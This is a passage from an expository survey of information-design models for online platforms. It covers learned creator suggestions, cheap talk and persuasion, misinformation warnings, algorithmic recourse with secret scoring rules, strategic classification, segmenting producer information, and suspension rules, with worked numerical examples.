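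Zhang and colleagues conclude that viewing depends more on the platform's recommendations and promotion than on creators' plans. In their simulation, a new video is first shown to about 100 people and reaches a larger audience only if they respond well. Their planner also advised each creator separately, while LoRe learned from clicks across the whole market. Their weaker results could therefore come from the simulation or from the kind of advice.

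### Is this cheap talk?

Zhao and colleagues first presented LoRe as Bayesian persuasion. In their February 2026 revision, they describe it as cheap talk and argue that platforms have no incentive to mislead creators. The suggestions do resemble cheap talk, because they are costless and come without commitment.

However, LoRe trains a fixed policy, which has the same form as a signalling scheme. To use it for persuasion, the platform would have to announce the policy and make sure that creators did best by following its suggestions. LoRe doesn't include this obedience condition. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds the condition into a learned signalling scheme and reports that it greatly improved performance.

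The simulated creators also don't behave like the receivers in either theory. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the central question about cheap talk is whether informative communication is self-enforcing, meaning that neither side would gain by abandoning it. Answering that question requires creators who consider why the platform sends each suggestion. Zhao and colleagues' creators instead follow suggestions with a certain probability, which is the same for useless and good suggestions, at least until their trust changes.

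One of the simpler methods in the main test shows the effect of this assumption. It recommends to each creator the genre in which her own work has received the most clicks. A fully rational creator would learn nothing from this suggestion, because she already has the information. Yet the average number of active creators on the YouTube data was 14.7 with these suggestions and 11.8 without. A reminder might help a real creator too, but the simulated creators change their behaviour even when a suggestion gives them no new information.

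The claim that platforms have no reason to mislead creators depends on what the platforms are trying to maximise. Every user click in the simulation goes to some creator, so maximising total clicks also maximises the creators' combined clicks, but an individual creator may still lose. Suppose she gets 10 clicks in a crowded genre and would get 6 in a neglected one. If she moves and her former rivals pick up 8 of her 10 clicks, total clicks rise by 4 while hers fall by 4. LoRe could therefore increase total clicks by suggesting a move that she would be better off refusing. If trust can change, LoRe may learn to avoid such suggestions to keep her trust for later, but that doesn't protect her from the first one.

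A platform might also care about advertising income or the cost of paying creators. If LoRe's reward were advertising income, it could learn to push creators towards genres that advertisers like, even if those genres brought creators fewer clicks. The simulated creators would not anticipate this, even if the platform's motive were obvious.

### When the adviser has its own interests

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study a learning adviser whose audience does take its motives into account. They use a version of Crawford and Sobel's model, as did the earlier example of a platform advising a creator on series length. The sender learns from experience which message gives it the highest payoff in each state. The receiver knows the sender's current policy, works out what each message implies and does what is best for itself.

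Calvano and colleagues explain why this is cheap talk and not persuasion. The sender learns by occasionally trying a different message, but the receiver can't tell when this is happening, so the sender never sees how a receiver who knew about the change would respond. The sender also ignores how using a message in one state changes what the receiver infers from it in other states.

When both sides want the same thing, the sender learns to be informative even if its messages start out meaningless. In simulations with 21 possible states, communication achieved at least 98 percent of the possible benefit. It never reached 100 percent, partly because the receiver knows that any message might be an experiment and responds cautiously. The sender then has a reason to exaggerate to compensate.

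When the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does, the messages never settle into a stable meaning. For example, a platform that wants a longer series than the creator does starts saying "70 episodes" when the ideal number is 60. The creator learns to discount the figure, and the platform exaggerates further. In the simulations, the sender typically used a single message for all states above a threshold, but its messages about lower states remained highly informative. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

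This result depends on the receiver keeping up with the sender. A creator who still took "70" literally would make 10 episodes too many. Calvano and colleagues find that the result also holds if the receiver has to learn, as long as the receiver learns faster than the sender. But creators who see only their own suggestions and results may struggle to keep up with a platform that learns from everyone's. The model also has only one receiver at a time, so it doesn't cover creators who compete for the same audience.

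### What a test on people would need

A live test of LoRe would have to split creators as well as users into treatment and control groups, as the Instagram test did. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a similar design at Kwai, a short-video platform with over 10 million creators. Kwai assigned different creators to each group and counted how many posted each day. A test of LoRe would also need to record how often creators followed its suggestions and whether those who did gained or lost clicks.

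Training on real creators could be slow. With 50 simulated participants, LoRe needed almost 70 rounds to settle on a policy. If each round took a week, creators would spend more than a year getting suggestions from a system that was still learning. The platform could train LoRe in a simulation first, but this would help only if the simulated creators responded to suggestions much like real ones.

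## Revealing only part of what the platform knows: misinformation warnings and hidden scoring rules

LoRe learns which suggestions its simulated creators act on, but it doesn't ensure that a rational creator would want to follow them. Two other models do ensure this for the people they advise. In one, a platform warns people who are about to post something false. In the other, a lender with a secret scoring rule advises applicants on how to improve. Both the platform and the lender announce in advance how they will choose their messages, and they deliberately reveal less than they know.

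### A warning before posting

*A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (Hossain, Mladenovic and colleagues, 2024) models a creator who has drafted a post and is deciding whether to share it. The state is how popular the post would be and how much misinformation it contains. The creator knows how often each combination occurs among her posts, but not which one applies to this draft. She cares about popularity and may not care about truth. The platform predicts the draft's popularity and level of misinformation, and wants to reduce misinformation without losing too much engagement.

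In their numerical example, half of all drafts would be popular if shared, 30 percent are false, and popularity does not depend on truth. The creator's utility from a popular post is 1 if she shares it and −2 if she holds it back, because she misses out. Her utility from an unpopular post is −1 if she shares it and 0 if she holds it back. The platform's utility from a shared post is 2 if the post is true and popular, 1 if it is true and unpopular, −1 if it is false and unpopular, and −3 if it is false and popular. The platform also loses 1 when the creator holds back a true, popular post.

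Suppose first that the platform predicts perfectly. Of 100 drafts, 35 are true and popular, 35 true and unpopular, 15 false and popular, and 15 false and unpopular. If the platform tells the creator nothing, she shares them all. If it tells her everything, she shares only the 50 popular ones. In both cases, 30 percent of what she shares is false.

The platform can do better by giving the same warning for two kinds of draft. It sends "don't share" for all 15 false, unpopular drafts and for 5 of the 15 false, popular ones, and "share" for the rest. A creator who gets the warning knows that a quarter of such drafts would be popular. If she shared, she would gain 3 on each of the 5 popular drafts and lose 1 on each of the 15 unpopular ones. Her average gain would be zero, so she is just willing to hold back.

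| What the platform reveals | Posts shared | False posts shared | Creator's total payoff | Platform's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0 | 45 |
| Everything | 50 | 15 (30%) | 50 | 25 |
| Merged warning | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 0 | 75 |

The platform could also stop the last ten false posts by extending the warning to all the false, popular drafts and to 30 of the true, unpopular ones. The creator would then share only 40 posts, all true, and the platform's payoff would again be 75. With these payoffs, the platform has no reason to prefer the version without misinformation.

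As with the documentary, the creator gains nothing on average from listening to the platform. For five of the drafts, the platform advises against sharing even though it knows that sharing would benefit her. These warnings are deceptive and damaging by Sobel's definitions, but Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani would not call them deceptive if she knows the rule. Unlike in the documentary example, her loss protects the people who would have read the false posts.

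Hossain and colleagues also prove that a creator who cares only about popularity needs to know only how the warnings relate to popularity. The platform can therefore withhold the role misinformation plays in the warnings. But if it told her that it warned her because the post would be unpopular, it would be misreporting its reason.

### When the platform's predictions are wrong

Real predictions contain errors, which limit what the platform can communicate. Write θ for the true state and θ̂ for the predicted one, and let Q(θ̂ | θ) be the probability of each prediction given the truth. If the platform recommends action a with probability φ(a | θ̂), the creator in state θ receives that recommendation with probability

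ψ(a | θ) = Σ φ(a | θ̂) · Q(θ̂ | θ),

where the sum runs over all predictions. With λ(θ) for the starting probabilities and u for the platform's payoff, the platform chooses φ to maximise

Σ λ(θ) · ψ(a | θ) · u(a, θ),

summed over all states and actions. The scheme must also satisfy the obedience condition from the documentary example, with ψ in place of φ, and the probabilities φ must add up to 1 for each prediction. This is still a linear program, but the platform can now use only those schemes ψ that its predictions allow.

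In the example, Hossain and colleagues assume that the platform's predictions of truth and popularity are each correct 90 percent of the time. The best warning then covers all drafts that look false and unpopular, but only 23 percent of those that look false and popular, down from a third. False posts make up 17 percent of those shared. About one in five drafts that trigger a warning is true.

The platform also needs to know its own error rate for the warnings to work. If it sent the same warnings but predicted popularity correctly only 80 percent of the time, 31 percent of the drafts that triggered them would be popular. That is above the 25 percent limit, so a creator who knew the true error rate would ignore every warning.

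Hossain and colleagues study whether a more accurate classifier always helps the platform, for classifiers with symmetric errors, which mistake A for B as often as B for A. Replacing one such classifier with another is guaranteed not to lower the platform's best payoff, whatever the payoffs and starting probabilities, if and only if each column of the old matrix Q is a weighted average of columns of the new one. When this condition holds, the platform can reproduce the old classifier by adding noise to the new one, so it loses no options.

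A classifier that makes fewer errors overall is not always better for the platform. Suppose one classifier confuses true posts with doubtful ones 10 percent of the time but always recognises false ones. Another confuses doubtful posts with false ones 5 percent of the time and makes no other mistakes. The second is more accurate, but it can't identify false posts with certainty, and adding noise to its output wouldn't change that. In some cases, the platform would therefore do better with the first.

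Hossain and colleagues had no suitable public data, so they tested the method on randomly generated payoffs and starting probabilities, with three levels each of popularity and misinformation. The warnings reduced misinformation among shared posts by about 10 percent when both classifiers were poor, and by about 20 percent when their error rates were below 15 percent. Errors about misinformation mattered more than errors about popularity. The simulated creators always followed recommendations that were in their interest to follow, so these figures show what the method could achieve if creators responded ideally.

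In the model, warnings can also change what creators write. In each round, the mix of drafts moves towards the mix of posts that creators shared in the previous round. If the platform always chooses the best warning for the current round, the mix of drafts eventually settles at the mix of posts shared in the first round. In the example with perfect predictions, 12.5 percent of drafts would then be false, and all of those would be popular. The platform would gain nothing from further warnings, because no false, unpopular drafts would be left to merge with the popular ones.

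Field evidence gives some reason to doubt that creators change this easily. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, studied Community Notes, X's system for attaching user-written corrections to misleading posts. Their sample of 19,854 accounts included users who received a correction and a comparison group whose posts had received only proposed notes that X did not display. They compared how much the two groups posted in the four weeks before and after. After a first correction, the number of posts changed by −0.1 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 2.6 percent). Misleading posts did not fall detectably either. Among the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been most misleading, posting rose by 10.2 percent.

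These corrections were public and came after the post, so they could embarrass people in a way that a private warning would not. They also appealed to accuracy, whereas Hossain and colleagues' warnings appeal to the creator's interest in being popular. The study therefore doesn't test their method, but it shows that telling people they have posted something misleading may not change what they post next. Hossain and colleagues expect little effect on people who spread misinformation on purpose. *Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (2024) models a platform that tags posts for readers instead of warning creators. In this model, the amount of false content depends on how much effort content providers put into finding out the truth.

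### Advice from a lender with a secret rule

Creators often want to know both what audiences want and how the platform will rank a post. Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, study a similar problem in lending. Algorithmic recourse means telling people what they could change to get a better decision from an automated system. The lender keeps its scoring rule secret, partly to stop applicants from gaming it, but recommends an action such as paying off debt. Before it trains the scoring model, the lender commits to a policy for choosing recommendations.

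Here the state θ is the rule itself. Applicants don't know it but have a shared starting belief about it. The incentive-compatibility condition is

E[ r(a, θ) | a recommended ] ≥ E[ r(b, θ) | a recommended ]

for every recommended action a and alternative b, where r is the applicant's payoff: 1 for approval or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the action. This is the obedience condition again, written as an average over the rules that the applicant still considers possible.

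Suppose that paying off debt costs an applicant 0.5. There are three possibilities: she will get the loan anyway, she won't get it whatever she does, or paying off the debt makes the difference. Let π be the probability that it makes the difference. The lender wants her to pay off the debt in every case. It always recommends this when it makes the difference, and otherwise recommends it with probability q. Harris and colleagues show that she will follow the advice if q is at most

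π(2 − c) / [c(1 − π)],

where c is the cost, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With π = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the limit is 0.75.

| What the lender reveals | Chance that she pays off the debt | Her expected gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The whole rule | 20% | 0.3 |
| A recommendation, with q = 0.75 | 80% | 0 |

Three quarters of the applicants who follow this recommendation pay off debt without changing the decision. Harris and colleagues write that persuasion never leaves applicants worse off, but that is true only compared with giving them no information. Here, an applicant would do better if she knew the rule. The lender's advantage can also be much larger than in this example. If paying off the debt costs 0.02 and changes the decision 0.99 percent of the time, recommendations get 99 percent of applicants to do it, compared with under 1 percent if the lender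 publishes the rule and none if it says nothing.

The lender can find its best policy by linear programming, but with many features and actions the program may become too large to solve. Harris and colleagues give a faster method that samples possible rules. With high probability it comes close to the best payoff, though applicants may gain slightly by ignoring the lender's advice.

They tested the best policy using data on home-equity borrowers. They trained a scoring model on four features, such as the share of payments made on time, and simulated how 1,320 people would respond to advice about improving them. Recommendations did at least as well for the lender as full disclosure or silence in every setting, and their advantage grew as applicants became less certain of the scoring rule. In theory, the best policy can't do worse than either alternative, so the experiment only measures how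 much better it does. The researchers made up the costs of the actions and assumed that everyone responds rationally.

### Creators compete and compare notes

A platform with a secret ranking rule could advise creators in the same way, for example by recommending captions or longer videos. The obedience condition would still apply, and the platform would still be tempted to recommend changes that help it more than the creator. But Harris and colleagues assume that each person's dealings with the lender are independent of everyone else's, which is not true of creators.

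One reason is competition. Suppose ten equally good creators compete for five places on a page, and videos with captions rank ahead of those without. If only one creator adds captions, her chance of a place rises from 50% to 100%. If all ten add them, each is back to a 50% chance, and all have the added burden of captioning. Advice that is worth following when nobody else does may therefore fail obedience when everybody gets it, like the niche suggestion sent to both creators.

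Creators can also pool what they learn. Suppose ten creators make videos so similar that the ranking rule treats them alike, and ignore competition between them. The platform uses the probabilities from the lending example and draws each creator's recommendation separately. If a change would help, all ten get the recommendation. If it wouldn't, each gets it with probability 0.75, and the chance that all ten do is below 6 percent. If even one creator reports not receiving it, the others know the change wouldn't help. By sharing their recommendations, they would make the change only about 25 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if each acted alone and 20 percent if the platform published the rule.

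The platform could avoid this by sending all ten the same message. But creators can also compare results, so those who tried the change early could tell the rest whether it had helped. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people who see several recommendations may be able to work out the rule, and they leave public advice to future work.

### Creators who do not respond as expected

Both models push the receiver to the point of indifference, where a small departure from perfect rationality can undo the plan. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, examine people who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule but sometimes choose the worse option. The probability that such a person takes an action with expected gain g is

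1 / (1 + exp(−βg)),

where a higher β means more consistent choices. When g is zero, this is one half, whatever β is.

In the documentary example, this removes the whole benefit of the noisy rule. If a film is certain to gain her 1, a creator with β = 5 makes it more than 99 percent of the time. But the message "make it" leaves her indifferent, so she follows it only half the time and makes the film with probability 0.30, the same as under full disclosure. The platform does better by saying "make it" in only about a fifth of low-demand cases, instead of three sevenths. This makes the advice more reliable, so the probability that she makes the film rises to 0.38 and her expected gain rises from about zero to 0.13.

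Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a platform that always wants people to take the same action. Its best policy, which economists call censorship, is to put all sufficiently favourable cases under one message, such as a quality badge, and reveal the others individually. The less consistently people choose, the fewer cases the badge should cover. A platform that doesn't know β can choose a badge that achieves at least 89.96 percent of what it could get if it knew β, whereas a badge designed for perfectly rational people may achieve only 50 percent.

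This theorem doesn't cover Hossain and colleagues' platform, which wants creators to share some posts and not others, but the platform's warning has the same weakness. If creators followed only half of the warnings in the example with perfect predictions, they would share 90 posts, and 20 of those would be false, or 22 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

Other people choose sensibly but don't change their beliefs enough. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), experiments have documented this well. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model it as a belief that moves only a fraction α of the way from the starting probability to the one Bayes's rule gives. To bring such a person from a starting belief of μ to a required belief of t, the message must justify a belief of

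μ + (t − μ)/α.

For the documentary, with α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.3 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.7. The platform can then say "make it" in at most 18 percent of low-demand cases, and the film gets made with probability 0.43 instead of 0.6. The creator benefits from her stubbornness because the platform has to give her better information. If α is below 2/7, even certain news of high demand won't persuade her.

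Misinformation warnings are more fragile. At α = 0.5, the creator in the example holds back only if the warning means that her post is certain to be unpopular, so the platform can't give the warning for any popular posts. If the platform predicts popularity with 90 percent accuracy, it can never be certain, and no warning will make her hold back unless α is at least 0.625.

Pan and colleagues show that a platform can learn a person's α by starting with convincing messages and gradually making them less informative. It moves cautiously because a slightly too informative message is only a little worse for the platform, while one that is not informative enough doesn't persuade the person at all. The platform can then find how little it can tell each person and still persuade them.

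### The case for publishing the rule

A platform may hide its ranking rule to prevent gaming, but secrecy can make its decisions worse. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who adjusts a hidden rule while people guess it from past versions. Because those guesses can be wrong, some people change their profiles even when the change can't help them, which hides their original profiles from the decision-maker. If people give each past rule γ times the weight of the one after it, secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or about ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier depends on how many profiles people can disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results, but creators do study what a platform rewarded in the past.

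Partial disclosure can also improve decisions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes reveal enough for qualified people to pass but not enough for unqualified people to pass. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the decision-maker announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. People don't know how likely each rule is and act only if they can satisfy all of them. In general, neither full disclosure nor complete secrecy gives the most accurate decisions.

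This ambiguity burdens qualified people. Suppose a platform promotes videos that score above a threshold, and says only that the threshold is between 60 and 70. A creator whose video scores 65 has to reach 70 to be sure, even if the real threshold is 62 and she has already passed. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, for any set of possible rules, adding more never reduces the effort qualified people need to guarantee success. They also consider a regulator that limits how vague the announcement can be, as a legal duty to disclose the main ranking parameters might.

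A platform that strategically withholds information may also lose trust. Neither of the two main models includes this loss, since their receivers believe the announced policy and never stop listening. Pan and colleagues' α could help describe it, although they treat α as fixed. If creators discovered how the documentary platform chose its messages and halved the weight they gave them, the noisy rule would still get more films made than full disclosure. If the weight fell below 2/7, even good news from the platform would no longer persuade creators, though figures they could check themselves might. Hossain and colleagues accept that their method requires a platform to keep to its announced scheme, and they want strong regulatory guidelines as well as the threat of lost reputation.

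The case for publishing a ranking rule is stronger when the rule rewards real improvements. Creators then avoid pointless work, and the platform doesn't need them to trust its recommendations. If tricks can raise a score as easily as quality can, withholding some details may protect users. But in Immorlica and colleagues' model, secrecy can also lower quality because creators spend effort working out the rule.

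A platform has a better reason for partial disclosure when it is dealing with misinformation, because readers benefit when a creator holds back a false post. But a merged warning works through her wish to be popular, so it still gives her no reason to write more accurately. The platform could instead tell her that the post appears to be false and explain why. Chuai and colleagues cite research finding that explaining content removals reduced later violations.

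## Controlling what producers know about their audience, and punishing those who mislead it

A misinformation warning works because the platform knows something about a post that its author doesn't, but a creator who recommends a product may know more about it than the platform does. For example, a creator who sells a course knows whether it is good, while the platform knows which viewers are easiest to persuade. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) models a platform that wants to protect users in this situation. The platform controls what the producer learns about each user and can suspend producers who mislead people. The paper's examples are sellers on sites such as Amazon and eBay, but the model also fits creators who promote products.

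### Two stages of persuasion

A product is good with probability μ and bad otherwise. A user of type θ gains θ from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, so users with a higher θ are easier to persuade. The producer earns 1 from every sale, whatever the quality. The platform wants average user welfare to be as high as possible. The order of events is:

1. The platform commits to a signalling scheme, which determines what it will tell the producer about each user.
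2. The producer sees the scheme and commits to how often she will recommend a bad product after each signal.
3. A user arrives. The platform sees the user's type and sends the producer a signal.
4. The producer learns whether the product is good, and recommends it or not according to her rule.
5. The user, who knows how often the producer recommends bad products after that signal, decides whether to buy.

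The producer always recommends good products, so her only real choice is p, the probability of recommending a bad one. A user who follows her recommendations expects a gain of μθ − (1 − μ)p, and is willing to follow them as long as

p ≤ μθ/(1 − μ).

This threshold is the highest rate of false recommendation that the user tolerates. With μ = 0.3 and θ = 1, it is 3/7, the same limit as in the documentary example. A producer who knows the user's type sets p at the threshold, which leaves the user no better off than if he had ignored her.

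### Hiding who is easy to persuade

Suppose a third of products are good, 20 percent of users are cautious (θ = 0.5) and 80 percent are eager (θ = 1). Cautious users tolerate a false recommendation rate of 0.25, and eager users tolerate 0.5.

A producer who knows nothing about the user can choose p = 0.25, so that everyone follows her recommendations. She then makes a sale with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.5. If she chooses p = 0.5, only eager users follow her, and she makes a sale with probability 0.8 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.533. She therefore chooses p = 0.5. Cautious users ignore her and eager users gain nothing on average, so user welfare is zero.

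If the platform tells her each user's type, she uses 0.25 for cautious users and 0.5 for eager ones. Her earnings rise to 0.633, and user welfare is still zero.

Users do better if the platform reveals only part of what it knows. It puts all the cautious users and three quarters of the eager ones in one segment and the other eager users in a second, and tells the producer only which segment a user belongs to. In the first segment, she earns 0.5 per user with either p = 0.25 or p = 0.5 (0.75 × 0.667 = 0.5), and Arieli and colleagues assume that she chooses the lower rate when indifferent. The eager users in this segment, who are 60 percent of all users, then gain 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/6 each, so average user welfare is 0.1.

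| What the producer knows | Producer's earnings | User welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.533 | 0 | 0.533 |
| The user's segment | 0.533 | 0.1 | 0.633 |
| The user's type | 0.633 | 0 | 0.633 |

To keep the cautious users in a segment, the producer has to mislead people less often. This protects the eager users in the segment, but the cautious users gain nothing from it.

With slightly more eager users in the first segment, the producer would switch to p = 0.5 and user welfare would fall back to zero. A platform that isn't sure of its figures can leave a margin by putting fewer eager users in that segment. If the eager users placed there make up 55 percent of all users, instead of 60 percent, the producer strictly prefers the lower rate and user welfare is still 0.092. A platform that also cares about the producer, perhaps because it takes a share of her sales, can choose at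 random between the 60 percent scheme and full disclosure. With equal chances, the producer earns 0.583 and users get 0.05.

The platform tells the producer nothing false here. It withholds information worth 0.1 to her, but she earns as much as she would with no information.

### False recommendations as prices

Arieli and colleagues find the best segments by recasting the problem as one about prices. They give each user a value of μ(1 + θ) and treat the producer's overall probability of recommending the product, μ + (1 − μ)p, as a price. The user's value minus this price is μθ − (1 − μ)p, which is what the user gains by following the producer's recommendations. A producer who recommends bad products more often is in effect charging a higher price. In the example, cautious users have a value of 0.5 and eager users 0.667.

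Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, had already solved the pricing problem for a monopolist who can charge a different price in each segment of a market. Consumers can't end up worse off than if they bought nothing, the seller can't earn less than with a single price for everyone, and the two together can't get more than the total gains from trade. They prove that each outcome within these limits results from some segmentation.

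In the best segmentation for consumers, the first segment contains everyone with the lowest value and the same fraction of every other group. That fraction makes the seller indifferent between charging the lowest value and charging the original single price. The same procedure then divides the remaining consumers. Suppose five equally large groups value a product at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and it costs nothing to make. With a single price, the seller charges 3 and earns 1.8 per consumer, while consumers gain 0.6 on average. The first segment contains everyone with a value of 1 and a fifth of each other group. Repeating the procedure gives three segments with prices of 1, 2 and 3. Consumers' average gain doubles to 1.2, and the seller still earns 1.8 per consumer.

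The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of user types, so a platform could do it for many types. Arieli and colleagues show that the translation also works in some cases with more than two levels of quality, such as when a product may be either broken or one of several decent versions.

Bergemann and colleagues note that consumers would have a reason to mislead even a benevolent intermediary, because it treats consumers who have the same value differently. In the two-type example, an eager user has a three in four chance of being in the better segment, so his expected gain is 1/8. If he passed as cautious, he would be certain to be in that segment, and his expected gain would rise to 1/6. If every eager user did this, the platform could no longer tell the types apart, and the producer would go back to misleading half the time.

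### Suspending producers who lie

Segmentation reduces false recommendations but doesn't end them. In the repeated version of the model, the platform also chooses some signals after which the producer must never recommend a bad product. The platform learns from reviews or returns whether each product sold was bad. If a user bought a bad product after one of these signals, the platform suspends the producer permanently. After any other signal, the producer can mislead users without punishment. The suspension resembles Hu and colleagues' rule of dropping creators whose quality falls too low, but it punishes misleading a user rather than low quality.

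A suspended producer earns ū per period elsewhere. Let V be her average earnings if she obeys the platform, and suppose she values the next period's earnings at δ times this period's. One false sale brings her 1 now, while suspension costs her V − ū in every later period. Honesty is therefore worthwhile if

V − ū ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Arieli and colleagues state one such condition for each type of user, and this is the strictest of them.

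If the platform demands honesty after every signal, the producer sells only good products. In the example, she then earns 1/3 and users get 0.3. How patient she needs to be depends on what she could earn after a suspension:

| Earnings after suspension (ū) | Lowest δ at which she is always honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 1/3 or more | None |

In the last case, she could earn at least as much elsewhere as by being honest. Arieli and colleagues write that the platform can demand complete honesty from any sufficiently patient producer. However, they allow ū to be anything below her earnings with no information (0.533 here), and their claim fails when ū is 1/3 or more.

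When the producer is less patient, the platform can demand honesty towards fewer users. With δ = 0.75 and ū = 0.1, she has to earn at least 0.433 for honesty to be worthwhile. The platform could demand honesty towards a random half of users and use the two segments for the rest. She would earn 0.333 from the first half and 0.533 from the second, which averages 0.433, and user welfare would be 0.2. The higher earnings from users she is allowed to mislead make it worthwhile for her to be honest with the others. At δ = 0.7, user welfare is only 0.105, and at lower values of δ the threat of suspension adds nothing to segmentation.

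As the producer becomes less patient in Arieli and colleagues' numerical example, the users who get honest recommendations are increasingly those who are hardest to persuade. Arieli and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness, but their own condition doesn't depend on which users the platform protects, so a random selection can achieve the same average welfare. The pattern may only reflect which of several equally good solutions their search found.

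The model also assumes that the producer keeps to her announced rate when the platform doesn't demand honesty, although she would gain by breaking her rule, like the platform in the documentary example. *Persuasion for the long run* examines a sender whose credibility comes only from wanting a good public record. When all feedback is public, persuasion often requires costly punishment, even if the record is always accurate. The working paper, *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, explains that a sender will stick to lying only some of the time if each lie brings an expected punishment that cancels its benefit. Publishing only coarse summary statistics of the record can avoid this cost.

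### When the platform punishes the wrong producer

Reviews and returns are unreliable evidence of dishonesty. Arieli and colleagues note that their model can allow for such errors but don't work through an example. Suppose the report on each purchase is correct 90 percent of the time. An honest producer gets a bad report on one sale in ten, so a platform that suspends people after a single bad report removes her after ten sales on average. Her users lose too, since in the model they get nothing after she leaves.

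Errors also weaken the incentive to be honest, because some false sales escape detection and an honest producer expects a shorter career. With ū = 0.1, complete honesty now requires a δ of 0.85 instead of 0.81. If fewer than about 59 percent of reports are correct, no amount of patience is enough to sustain complete honesty.

Platforms can limit wrongful suspensions by waiting for more evidence. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes how YouTube first issues a warning, then temporarily restricts posting after each strike, and removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Facebook also starts with a warning and then imposes increasingly strict limits. Some abuse-detection systems apply a milder penalty when a detection is less certain, such as removing fake engagement instead of the account.

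Suppose a platform suspends producers who get three or more bad reports in ten sales, and 90 percent of reports are correct. An honest producer has a 7 percent chance of suspension, compared with 95 percent for one whose products are bad half the time. But under this rule, a producer with a clean record can mislead a user or two with little risk of suspension.

Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, studies a similar problem on sites like eBay. Careful sellers may still get bad ratings because parcels arrive damaged or buyers misunderstand a description. He finds that ratings can keep sellers' effort high, but that some loss is unavoidable however much of their history the site publishes. Publishing only the latest rating works as well as publishing a long record. Treating a missing rating as positive works best.

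A seller who can return under a new name has little to fear from suspension (in Arieli and colleagues' terms, her ū is close to V). Dellarocas proposes giving every newcomer the worst possible starting record, but this also penalises honest newcomers. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, which models eBay, a damaged record creates another problem because a seller puts in less effort after her first negative rating, which makes further ones more likely.

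There is some evidence that ratings make real people more honest. In *Reputation and market structure in experimental platforms*, Solimine and Isaac (2023) set up a laboratory market in which sellers could advertise any quality they liked. Adding a rating system made the market substantially more efficient, mainly because sellers advertised falsely less often, but some inefficiency remained.

### Improving quality without measuring it

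Suspension works only if the platform eventually finds out what was false. For some health advice or political claims, it may never find out. In *Deprioritizing Content*, Szydlowski (2023) looks for rules that make influencers post better information even when the platform can't judge its quality.

In his model, followers arrive steadily, read one post, act on it and leave. The influencer can offer careful posts, easy posts or both. Careful posts lead to better decisions but take more effort to read. Some followers arrive interested in the topic, while others may become interested later.

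Suppose a careful post is worth 5 to an interested follower and 1 to a less interested one, after subtracting the effort of reading, while an easy post is worth 4 and 3 respectively. Less interested followers become interested at a rate of 0.2 per day, and all followers also leave the platform at 0.2 per day, so a less interested follower has an even chance of becoming interested before he leaves. If the influencer offers only careful posts, waiting is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the less interested follower, more than the 1 he would get from reading now.

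Less interested followers therefore accumulate. The influencer would rather have them read careful posts, which are more likely to persuade them to act. But half of them will leave before they become interested, and an easy post would get everyone's attention immediately. If an easy post is worth more than half as much to her as a careful one, she will offer it. In the only equilibrium, she always offers both kinds of post.

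Szydlowski's first remedy is to show the influencer's content once, hide it for a fixed period, and repeat. In this example the period is about a week, after which only a quarter of the followers who waited would still be there. Three quarters of those remaining would have become interested, so the next careful post would be worth 4 to them on average. Waiting is therefore worth 4 × 1/4 = 1, no more than reading now, so less interested followers read the careful post straight away and no crowd builds up to tempt the influencer. With a gap of half a week, waiting would be worth 1.5 and the crowd would return.

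The second remedy is to pay the producer a share of advertising revenue only when she gets enough views. Suppose 100 followers arrive each day, half of them interested. If she offers only careful posts, the waiting group grows to about 125, of whom 25 become interested each day, so she gets about 75 views a day. An easy post would bring 125 views at once, but her daily views would then fall to 50 and take time to recover. If the platform requires 70 views a day, she would lose her advertising income for about four days. For this to work, the platform must also pay nothing for the spike, and the revenue at stake must outweigh the temptation to make an easy post.

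Unlike suspension, neither remedy requires the platform to decide what is false. Szydlowski notes that a platform able to measure quality could simply ban influencers who post bad information. But to choose the right gap or threshold, the platform still needs to know how quickly followers gain interest and leave. Periodically hiding content also penalises an influencer who would never have posted anything easy.

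Neither remedy makes followers better off by their own valuations. Without the remedies, an interested follower immediately reads a careful post worth 5, and a less interested follower reads an easy post worth 3. Periodic hiding makes the interested follower wait and gives the less interested one a post worth only 1. The revenue threshold doesn't affect the interested follower, but it makes the less interested one wait for an expected value of 2.5. The case for these rules must therefore depend on harm to other people, as with misinformation, or on followers overestimating what they get from easy posts.

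Szydlowski also assumes that followers arrive at the same rate whatever the influencer posts. If false content attracts new followers, a threshold may reward it. *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an investigation in which Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, found hundreds of accounts posting AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. Hendrix writes that the findings raise questions about TikTok's programme for paying creators.

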